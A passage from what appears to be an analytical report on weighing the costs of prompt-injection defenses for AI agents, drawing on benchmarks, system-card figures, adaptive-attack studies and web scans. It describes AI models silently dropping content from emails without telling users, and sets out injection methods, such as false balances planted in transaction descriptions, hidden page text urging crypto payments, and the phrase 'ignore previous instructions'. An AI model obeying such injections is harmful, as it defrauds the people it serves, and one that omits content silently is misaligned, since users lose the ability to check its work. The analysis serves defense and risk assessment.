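| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.6% | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 44.0% | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 98.0% | 31.7% | 122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% | 40.9% | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 94.0% | 37.3% | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the text out in 118 scenarios and acknowledged it every time. A clerk who reads "I disregarded an instruction in this email" can open the email and check. SecAlign lowered the 70B model's fidelity by only 12 points, but it tripled the silent omissions, which are worse because the user doesn't know to check. A deployer choosing between models should therefore compare how often they report their omissions as well as how much they omit.

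Some defended models also refuse harmless text because of its position in the prompt. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with StruQ, a defense that trains models to keep instructions and data apart, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The model refused 4% of the second questions without a defense and 34% with SecAlign, another defense. The researchers suggest that injections in the training data usually come late in the prompt, so the model learns to treat whatever comes late as suspect. A clerk who asks the assistant to pay a bill and then answer the supplier's question could have the second request refused. The clerk would see the refusal, but a benchmark that gives the agent one request at a time would miss the problem.

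### Tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI for tasks where the right action depends on what the agent finds while working. In some, the user names a condition, such as "transfer the money only if the balance is above $5,000". In others, the agent has to take a figure from a record, find the client who made the largest payment, choose the next tool, or follow instructions in a document the user pointed to. The attacks are tailored to the tasks, so for the transfer, the attacker writes a false balance into a transaction's description.

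None of the eight defenses tested did well on both utility and security. Progent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. Four simple defenses that rephrase or mark off untrusted text, or repeat or reinforce the instructions, left utility close to the undefended agent's and hardly improved security. Progent and Melon (which makes extra model calls to check the agent's actions) stopped nearly all attacks that called an unauthorised tool, but did little against attacks that used false figures or false conditions. In those attacks, the agent makes the kind of call the user asked for, but with the wrong amount or for the wrong reason.

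AgentPI has only 200 cases, and Wang and colleagues ran them on one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues' AgentDyn tests used stronger models and show the same pattern. With GPT-4o, two defenses based on prompt wording kept utility at 55% and 63%, compared with 53% for the undefended agent, but lowered attack success only from 38% to 28% and 31%. With Progent, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 13%.

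A defense's design does not reliably predict these losses. Wang and colleagues judged from the designs of 41 published defenses that 34 cannot handle tasks of this kind without human help. They expected the other seven, including Progent, to manage without it.

### Where each cost belongs

The expected value of giving a task to the agent was U × V − q × a × L, minus the running cost c. The costs in this section fit into that expression, but it would be easy to count some of them twice.

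| Effect of the defense | Where to count it | What not to add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses or visibly fails | Lower U | The clerk's time to do the task by hand, because V is the time the agent would have saved |
| The agent drops something and nobody notices | Lower U, plus the cost of the undetected error | The task's value a second time |
| The clerk must confirm an action | Higher c | A failed task |
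| The agent takes longer and someone waits | Higher c | Time in which the person does other work |
| The agent misses a deadline | Lower U | The wait, if nobody was waiting |
| The agent retries a blocked step | Higher c | The blocked step as a lost task |
| The agent loses content only under attack | Loss of utility under attack, times q | The same loss in benign utility |

Developers often report blocked steps as utility lost to a defense, but this can count the same loss twice, because a block that makes a task fail already lowers the completion score. *AgentBouncer* (2026) compared several defenses on coding agents, using 85 tasks without attacks. AgentSpec, a set of fixed rules, blocked 26% of harmless tool calls, yet the share of completed tasks fell only from 71% to 64%. Agents can often complete a task another way after a block, though this uses extra tokens. A filter based on the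 safety model Llama Guard blocked 72% of calls, and agents completed almost no tasks. With only 85 tasks, a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

Rare interruptions cost little if a person can resolve them. Across 123 ordinary tasks, the defense in *LivePI* (2026) sent 8 of 899 tool calls to review and blocked one. At the earlier figure of 17 cents per approval, the reviews cost about one cent per task.

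Losses under attack are usually small when multiplied by q, the fraction of tasks that contain an injection. In the AgentDyn tests, the PromptGuard2 detector did not measurably reduce GPT-4o's benign utility, but under attack the agent completed 21% of tasks instead of 56%, because the detector discards the whole tool result when it finds an injection. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection and a task is worth $5, this loss averages less than a fifth of a cent per task. The loss would matter if someone constantly sent injections to disrupt the agent.

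### The price of a silent omission

If a supplier's email mentions a $300 credit and the assistant pays the full bill, the wholesaler loses the benefit of the automated payment and must also discover the overpayment and recover the money. Let w be the share of tasks with an unnoticed error of this kind, and H the extra cost of one such error. The expected value per task becomes

U × V − w × H − q × a × L − c

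where U now excludes the tasks a benchmark wrongly marked as passed. The stricter configuration pays when

V × (U₀ − U₁) + H × (w₁ − w₀) + (c₁ − c₀) < q × (a₀ − a₁) × L

In the earlier example, isolation lowered utility by 10 points and was worthwhile if a successful attack cost more than $2,000. Suppose it also causes silent omissions in another 1% of tasks, which the benchmark scored as passes, and each omission costs $40 to fix. Lost work rises from 50 to 55 cents per task, and the undetected errors add 40 cents. This 45-cent increase is almost as large as the 50 cents lost to ten points of visible failures, and it raises the threshold to $3,800.

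A rate of 1% is plausible for some configurations. It would arise if 3% of tasks contained a note that changes the payment and the defense made the agent silently drop another third of those notes, roughly the increase SecAlign caused in the 70B model's tool-use scenarios. For a more capable model that reports what it leaves out, w could be close to zero, and c would include the clerk's time checking the reports. The rule for filtering suspicious passages needs the same correction, because losing a genuine passage costs V + H if nobody notices.

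The deployer should estimate w by counting the tasks that came out wrong, because counting dropped passages would overstate it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) makes this point about agents with a long-term memory. Its test contained no attacks, so every memory that a defense discarded was a false alarm, but some of those memories were irrelevant to the question or unreliable.

Ordinary audits are an inefficient way to measure how often silent omissions occur. If a clerk checks 300 payments and finds no silent omission, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The wholesaler would learn more by following SecFid's method. It could collect 100 supplier emails in which a note changes the correct payment, run both configurations on them, and multiply the difference in silent omission rates by the share of its real tasks that contain such notes.

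### The price of delay and computation

In the AgentPI tests, Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each step serves the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent. It used 1.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Melon took 1.9 times as long as the undefended agent. Progent took 79% as long, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals.

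Time per completed task, which is the time per attempt divided by the completion rate, shows whether a defense that shortens attempts saves time overall. An agent that takes 60 seconds per attempt and completes 90% of its tasks needs 67 seconds per completed task. If a defense cuts the time to 47 seconds and the completion rate to 30%, the agent needs 157 seconds. This figure is useful for comparing speeds, but it should not go into the formula, where c is the cost per task attempted. Dividing c by U would count the failures twice.

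How much a defense's extra cost matters depends on the value of the task. The undefended agent used about 4,500 input tokens and 470 output tokens per task, which comes to 1.4 cents at an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Task Shield raises the cost to 2.9 cents. The additional 1.5 cents hardly matters for a payment task worth $5, but it is half the value of an email-sorting task worth three cents.

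Delay can cost far more than the extra tokens. If a payment takes the undefended assistant one minute, a defense as slow as Task Shield adds about two minutes. If a clerk paid $30 an hour has to wait, the delay costs the company about $1.05, 70 times the cost of the tokens. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection and the defense lowers the attack success rate by 25 percentage points, the wait adds $4,200 to the loss per successful attack at which the defense breaks even, and the tokens add $60. If the assistant works overnight, the wait costs nothing unless a payment misses its deadline.

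Defenses differ widely in how much delay they add:

- The small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) takes about 39 milliseconds to scan a tool result on an ordinary processor, or less than a second for a task with 20 results.
- The system in *ToolFence* (2026) checks most actions with fixed code and asks a model about the rest. It took 1.8 times as long as no defense. Asking a model about every action took 3.6 times as long and let slightly more attacks through, 7.0% compared with 5.1%.
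- CaMeL and IPIGuard took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as no defense in the tests in *AttriGuard* (2026).

Published token counts can understate how much computation a defense adds. *AttriGuard* counts only the agent's tokens, so the work of any other model that a defense calls appears only in the running time. It also ran its tests under attack, where the undefended Gemini agent often obeyed the injections and used tokens on the attacker's task, which made the defenses' extra token use look smaller. A deployer should measure c on normal traffic and include every model call. The split between input and output tokens also matters, because *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay and energy use rise in proportion to output tokens.

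Extra computation can also replace more damaging defenses. In the SecFid tests, high reasoning effort raised security by an average of 12.6 points across seven commercial models and lowered fidelity by only 0.9 points. Hermon and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the additional tokens. At the prices assumed above, using ten times as many tokens would add about 12 cents to the cost of a payment, while a defense that silently drops a supplier's note in one task out of 100 would add 45 cents.

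## Attack tests as estimates of breach probability

A company can measure lost tasks and running costs on ordinary work, but measuring the attack success rate, *a*, requires attacking the agent. Such a test estimates the conditional probability that an injection succeeds once it has reached the agent, for a particular attacker, setting and number of attempts.

Testers usually make sure that the agent reads the injection. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 model in a browser, it selected environments in which the model always encounters the attack. The exposure rate q should therefore be the share of tasks in which the agent reads an injection. If one payment task in 100 involves a poisoned email, but an ordinary mail filter removes nine in ten of those emails before the accounts assistant opens them, q is one in 1,000.

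Multiplying the average success rate by the average loss can overstate the expected loss, because the attacks that succeed may be the ones that do little damage. Suppose half of all injections aim at a $50,000 payment and never work, while the other half put a misleading sentence into a summary, cost $20 to fix and work 4% of the time. The average success rate is 2% and the average potential loss is about $25,000, so multiplying them gives about $500 per injection, but the actual expected loss is 40 cents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a similar pattern in its browser tests, where every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario.

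### Published rates from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1

The security firm Gray Swan ran a prompt injection benchmark on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls injection "far from a solved problem".

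The results for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, depended on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the agent used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and 14 is the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If the Opus 4.6 test was the same size, the safeguards prevented breaches in three scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% figure runs from about 49% to 95%.

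Claude models eventually did so well on an older Gray Swan benchmark that it no longer showed differences between releases. Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its attacks come from public competitions and worked on many models. They are meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making unintended payments. The version Anthropic used for Opus 5 in July 2026 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version has 37 and 1,804.

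| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

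Rates differ widely between developers. In September, the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. A deployer may therefore lower *a* more by changing models than by adding a filter, and loses no completed tasks if the new model is at least as capable.

Newer models aren't always safer, though. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this release resisted prompt injection less well than its predecessor, probably because Anthropic had removed some training that was making the model dishonest. Rankings also change with the setting. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But in the July browser tests without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5, which did worse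 on the benchmark. A company whose agent works in a browser would have chosen badly if it had looked only at the benchmark.

These rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, describes Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A deployer that upgrades needs the rate for the new version.

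### What repeated attempts show

In Ebel and Mitra's model, attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. At Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

The shortfall shows that some cases are far easier to attack than others. The first few attempts break the easy cases and leave mostly hard ones. Of the cases that survived ten attempts, the next 90 broke 44%, or about 0.65% per attempt, a seventh of the starting rate. A simple model reproduces the measurements. It assumes that no attack works in 37% of cases and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. It predicts breach rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, and some of the slowdown may come from attempts that resembled one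 another.

The computer-use tests of Opus 5 in July are an extreme example. Testers made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the published average doesn't describe any of them. In the coding tests, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A deployer should ask for both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which any did, along with a description of those scenarios, because its own work may resemble one of them.

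When attempts are few, the risk grows almost in proportion to their number. In the September benchmark, the rates for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. If the attacks are fixed in advance, n attempts can't succeed more often than n times the single-attempt rate. Extrapolating beyond the tested range is much less reliable. For Opus 5 in July, the rate at 15 attempts was 2%, so the rate at 100 could be anywhere from 2% to about 13% (100/15 times as high), depending on how many scenarios no attack in the set can break.

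### What zero successes show

In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards, called auto mode. Auto mode combines probes, which scan incoming material for injections, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. No attacks succeeded with the safeguards on, while attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without them. The Decoder headlined its report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that the result of zero applied only with auto mode on.

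A true rate of zero is only one of the rates that could produce this result. The highest rate, p, that would still give no successes in 129 scenarios at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^129 = 0.05

which gives p = 2.3%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of scenarios. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but that treats ten attempts on one scenario as ten separate pieces of evidence. If a scenario is one that no attack can break, the second to tenth attempts on it add nothing.

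With one injection in 1,000 tasks and a loss of $100,000 per successful attack, an attack success rate of 2.3% means an expected loss of $2.30 per task, nearly half the value of a $5 payment task. To show that the expected loss is below one cent, Anthropic would need about 30,000 scenarios without a success. It would be easier for the wholesaler to limit what the assistant can pay, so that no attack can cost more than $1,000. The same 129 scenarios would then be enough to show that the expected loss is below 2.3 cents.

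Results for weaker models suggest that the true rate was well below 2.3% for these attacks. In the same scenarios, about 790 attempts against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, both using extended thinking, succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode on. If auto mode stops the same share of the attacks that get past Opus 5, which are 3.7% of attempts, roughly one attempt in 20,000 would succeed.

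But these calculations apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. According to Anthropic, testers developed the attacks for a later version of the browser test against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then ran them on newer ones. An attacker who spent weeks looking for a way past auto mode might do much better, and failures by attackers who did not try this can't rule that out, however many there are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

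### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Testing defenses with fixed attacks can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks repeatedly refined against each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them.

Anthropic's September results compare a weaker and a stronger attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. Both are versions of Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts on each scenario. Gray Swan trained the newer, stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had trained on the scenarios used in the test.

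| Model, using extended thinking | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and risk detection with each attempt. This fits a stranger writing to the wholesaler's mailbox, but it is less convincing for a widely sold coding agent, which an attacker can install and practise on.

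*SecPO*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), uses adaptive attacks both to train a model and to test it. The table compares three versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign is a version of SecAlign, the fine-tuned defense from the earlier comparisons. The adaptive attack is a search method from Nasr and colleagues' paper and makes up to 800 attempts on each of 80 cases.

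| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility | Success of fixed attacks | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.7% | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 90.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

None of the 949 fixed attacks worked on the SecPO model, so by the calculation for zero successes, the true success rate should be below about 0.3%. But the adaptive attacker succeeded in 7 of 80 cases. The confidence interval for that result, about 4% to 17%, is well above 0.3%.

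The break-even test depends on the difference between two attack success rates, a₀ − a₁, which can shrink or grow when the attacker is stronger. Against fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign lowers the rate by 24.7 points. With one injection in 1,000 tasks, a task value of $5 and the measured utility loss of 2.1 points, it pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than about $425. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowers the rate by only 2.5 points, which raises the threshold to about $4,200. Anthropic's probes lower the rate more when the attacker is stronger. On Opus 5, they lower it by 2.3 points under the older Shade attacker and by 72.7 points under the stronger one, so they are worth about 30 times as much to a company that faces the stronger attacker.

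SecPO changes two parts of Meta-SecAlign's training. An automated attacker first gets 240 attempts to find an injection that works on each training example, and the model learns from the best one. Chen and colleagues also change what the model should stay close to. Meta-SecAlign's training penalises the model for moving away from the undefended model's response to the injected text, which pulls it back towards obeying. In SecPO, the target is

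response to text with an injection = undefended model's response to the same text without it

Training against stronger attacks lowered the success rates of adaptive attacks by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new target lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

Finding the training attacks on a small model took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors. Chen and colleagues then reused those attacks to train the larger Qwen model, which took 7 hours on 8 processors. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, this second step costs about $220. That is a small one-off cost for a company that already runs an open-weight model, whereas a stricter isolation design reduces task utility on every task. A company that rents a closed model can't train it this way.

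The measured utility loss is zero, even on AgentDyn, where agents have to follow helpful instructions in what they read. Utility there was 71.7% before and after, but with only 60 tasks, this can't rule out a loss of several points. The training target is another reason for caution, because it rewards the model for answering as though the injected text were absent, which SecFid counts as dropping text. None of the utility scores Chen and colleagues report counts silent omissions, so a deployer would have to test for them separately.

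Attacks that resemble the user's own request remain the hardest to resist. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 more realistic attacks, 7.6% succeeded against the SecPO model. Of the 481 attacks whose aim was close in meaning to the user's task, 12.3% succeeded, compared with about 6% of the rest. An injection that changes the amount on an invoice is close to the user's task in this way, so the wholesaler should assume a rate closer to 12.3%.

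OpenAI's GPT-Red (July 2026) is another example of automated testing used for training. A model that has learned to resist one automated attacker will usually do well when the same attacker tests it, and the measured attack success rate will be lower than other attackers would achieve. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with attack methods they had not used in training.

### Why developers' rates are hard to compare

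A table of models from several developers may not rank them fairly, because the test conditions may have differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This probably understates Claude's lead. The origin of the attacks biases the comparison the other way. Models that contestants attacked directly in a competition do worse on the resulting benchmark, because the attacks suit their weaknesses. In July, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not comparable for this reason, and in September it left out every model that contestants had targeted.

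A benchmark can also change between two reports on the same model. From July to September, the rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Fable 5. Most of the increase probably comes from the added attacks and scenarios. The newer Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% in September, nearly four-fifths lower than Opus 5's rate on the same version of the test. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate would suggest that the risk had only halved.

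Some products switch models in the middle of a test. When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the tests with the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Nearly 10% of the attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% in the table is therefore mostly a rate for Opus 4.8. It is still the right figure for a coding deployment that triggers the switch as often as the test did. For an accounts assistant, which should seldom trigger the switch, the rate for Fable 5.1's own answers is more relevant. That rate is also uncertain, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

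Testing errors can also distort measured success rates. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" had let the newer Claude models reason before acting. After the correction, the success rate against Opus 5 without thinking in the computer-use tests rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. This error affected one developer's own comparison of two settings, and many more settings can differ in comparisons between companies. On DTaP-Bench, for example, the published rates are 7.6% for the SecPO model, 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for GPT-5.5, but each model ran in different agent software.

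The attack's label can also mislead. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found low failure rates for direct injection and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. Only the rate for attacks through tools and outside content can be used as *a* for an agent that reads other people's emails.

Attempt counts are not directly comparable between attacks, because they cover only what happens during the test and leave out earlier practice. Against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen, the search attack needed up to 800 attempts per case to succeed 93.7% of the time on a test of instruction following. PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, reached 94.0% with ten, but only after roughly 15,000 practice attempts against the same model.

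### How many attempts to assume

A deployer should match the number of attempts in the test to the way it counts attacks in q. Suppose ten fraudsters each send the wholesaler ten poisoned invoices a year, and the assistant runs on a model with Opus 4.5's rates. If the wholesaler counts 100 separate injections, each with a 4.7% chance of success, it can expect about 4.7 successful attacks. If it counts ten fraudsters, each with a 33.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, it can expect about 3.4 of them to succeed. Both counts are valid, but the first is appropriate if every success costs the wholesaler money, and the second if it would discover the first success and block the sender. Multiplying 100 injections by 33.6% would count the repeated attempts twice and give about 34 successes.

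How long a fraudster can keep trying depends on whether anyone notices the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, and each failure leads to the sender being blocked with probability *d*, the fraudster's overall chance of success is

a / (a + (1 − a) × d)

When *a* is much smaller than *d*, the fraudster's chance of success is close to a / d, so the number of attempts to assume is about 1 / d. If the single-attempt rate is 0.2% and the company notices one failure in ten, the fraudster succeeds 2.0% of the time. This rises to 9% if the company notices one in 50, and falls to 0.4% if it notices half.

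Noticing failed attacks can therefore help as much as using a better model. If the assistant tells the clerk that it ignored an instruction in an invoice, the company can block the sender; otherwise, the fraudster is free to try again. The formula assumes that the fraudster can't return under another name, which is easier to ensure if the mailbox accepts mail only from registered suppliers.

This kind of monitoring fails if an attacker can practice in private. Someone who rents the same model or buys the same agent may make hundreds of attempts that nobody sees before sending the wholesaler a first invoice. The adaptive rate is then a better estimate than the single-attempt rate, even though the wholesaler sees only one email. It will usually be too high, because Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clerk's request and the surrounding data, while an outsider doesn't know the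 request or the assistant's standing instructions.

| Who is attacking | Attempts to assume | Multiply the rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants the same injection on many websites | 1 | The number of tasks in which the agent reads it |
| A fraudster who keeps writing to the company, which notices one failure in ten | About 10 | The number of such fraudsters |
| An attacker who can practise on the same product | The largest number in any adaptive test of it | The number of such attackers |

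The wholesaler could also commission its own test, with 60 invoices based on real ones and ten attempts on each. If no attack succeeded, it would know only that this tester would probably succeed on fewer than 5% of such invoices. Even one success would be more useful, because it would identify a kind of invoice that the assistant should not handle alone.

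## What deployed agents show about attack frequency, approvals and default restrictions

In attack tests, the agent is certain to read the injection, so the tests can't measure the exposure rate q, which is how often agents read injections outside tests. To measure q, researchers have to examine the pages and messages that agents work with. Deployed products also show how carefully people check an agent's proposals and which features companies are willing to switch off for security.

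### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches, because tutorials and news articles about injection contain the same phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

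Few of the injections would cost a company much. The table shows their purposes, and an injection can have more than one. The table covers a wider set of 15,387 because Khodayari and colleagues added pages they found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

| Purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI system's output, mostly by asking for random or endless text | 8,894 | 7,311 |
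| Stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Run a destructive command (also counted in the first row) | 157 | 141 |
| Steal data or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Only the last two rows describe attacks that could do serious damage, and they cover at most 151 pages. Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted only the system's standing instructions. The classification has no category for payment fraud, but pages attempting it have appeared since. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

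Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026 and found a similar mixture. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, or to recommend one business over others. One tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make the assistant delete every file on the user's machine. Google judged that most of the destructive ones were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and found few signs of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had already published.

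Google gave no counts, so its scan can't be used to estimate q. Detections in the malicious categories did rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, although two data points are too few to establish a trend.

Researchers disagree about how organised this activity is. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought identical wording on several sites suggested organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also saw extensive copying, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found. The most common template is a request for random numbers, though, so shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime.

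### From a scan to a range for q

A scan gives the share of pages that contain an injection, and q is the share of tasks in which the agent reads one. If a share r of pages contains an injection and the agent reads n pages per task, then

q = 1 − (1 − r)^n

which is close to n × r when r is small. An agent that reads 20 pages per task would meet an injection of some kind in about one task in 6,200, using the rate of one page in 124,000.

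Most of those would be nuisances, so a deployer should estimate a separate q for attacks that could cause a large loss. Even if all 151 pages with destructive commands or attempted theft had come from Common Crawl, they would make up one page in eight million, and this agent would encounter one in about every 400,000 tasks.

That is too low for an upper estimate. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised wording, other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection to AI agents but a harmless page to the archive's crawler. If the scan found only one serious injection in ten, and the 32% rise every three months continued from October 2025 to December 2026 (a factor of about 3.7), the rate would be one task in 11,000.

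The range from one in 400,000 to one in 11,000 is wide but still useful for some decisions. In the earlier example, isolation lowered utility by 10 points and attack success by 25 points on tasks worth $5. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack cost more than $22,000 at the highest exposure rate, or $800,000 at the lowest. A successful attack on an agent that looks up product specifications and can't spend money is unlikely to cost even $22,000.

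Exposure to injections also varies widely between agents. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, which agents probably visit disproportionately often. But 25 hosts had 2,058 pages with injections in material from outside contributors, such as job postings and marketplace listings. An agent that reads listings on one of those sites all day would encounter far more injections than average.

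An agent's exposure to injections also depends on which parts of a page it receives. At least 45% of the Common Crawl injections were in HTTP headers, technical information sent with a page that browsers don't display. An agent that works from screenshots or extracted text never receives those injections. But extracting the text also removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, the models obeyed the injections 3.9% of the time with plain text and 1.1% with the full page code. Some of the difference arose because long page code didn't fit in smaller models' input limits.

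Commercial models obeyed the injected instructions in only 5 of 800 runs. A deployer who estimates the attack frequency q from a web scan should multiply it by a success rate measured on the same sort of attack. Using an adaptive attacker's success rate would overstate the risk by assuming that pranksters are as skilled as experts.

These nuisance injections also reduce utility, because some detectors discard a whole page when they find an injection. On the open web, that injection will usually be a joke, an advertisement or a copyright notice. Even a detector that never flagged ordinary text would therefore discard many useful pages to stop very few thefts.

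### Email and criminal tools

Web scans don't cover private mailboxes, and attackers who email the wholesaler's accounts assistant choose it deliberately. The wholesaler can instead estimate its exposure by searching its own archive for injections. It should also plant 100 test injections to measure how many the search finds. If the search finds 60 of those and no real injections in 40,000 past supplier emails, the true rate could still be as high as one email in 8,000, at 95% confidence. With three emails per payment task, q could be as high as one in 2,700, and the threshold for isolation would be about $5,300.

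An archive from before the assistant was deployed is a poor guide to how often it will receive hidden instructions, because fraudsters had no reason to write them to a human clerk. The wholesaler should therefore repeat the search after the assistant starts work. David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre recommends logging enough of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls to notice suspicious activity. This includes failed calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

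Criminals appear to expect to make money from prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw sellers on closed criminal forums develop, refine and advertise prompt injection tools, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same development in August but also relies on Proofpoint's research, so the two reports are one piece of evidence.

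Advertisements don't show how many people bought the tools or whether the tools work, but the price suggests what an attempt costs. A fraudster who pays $150 and sends 1,000 emails in a month spends 15 cents per attempt, compared with the $1 assumed in the earlier deterrence example. Deterring that fraudster would require cutting the success rate to about one in 67,000, rather than one in 10,000.

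### The assistant that received 6,000 attacks

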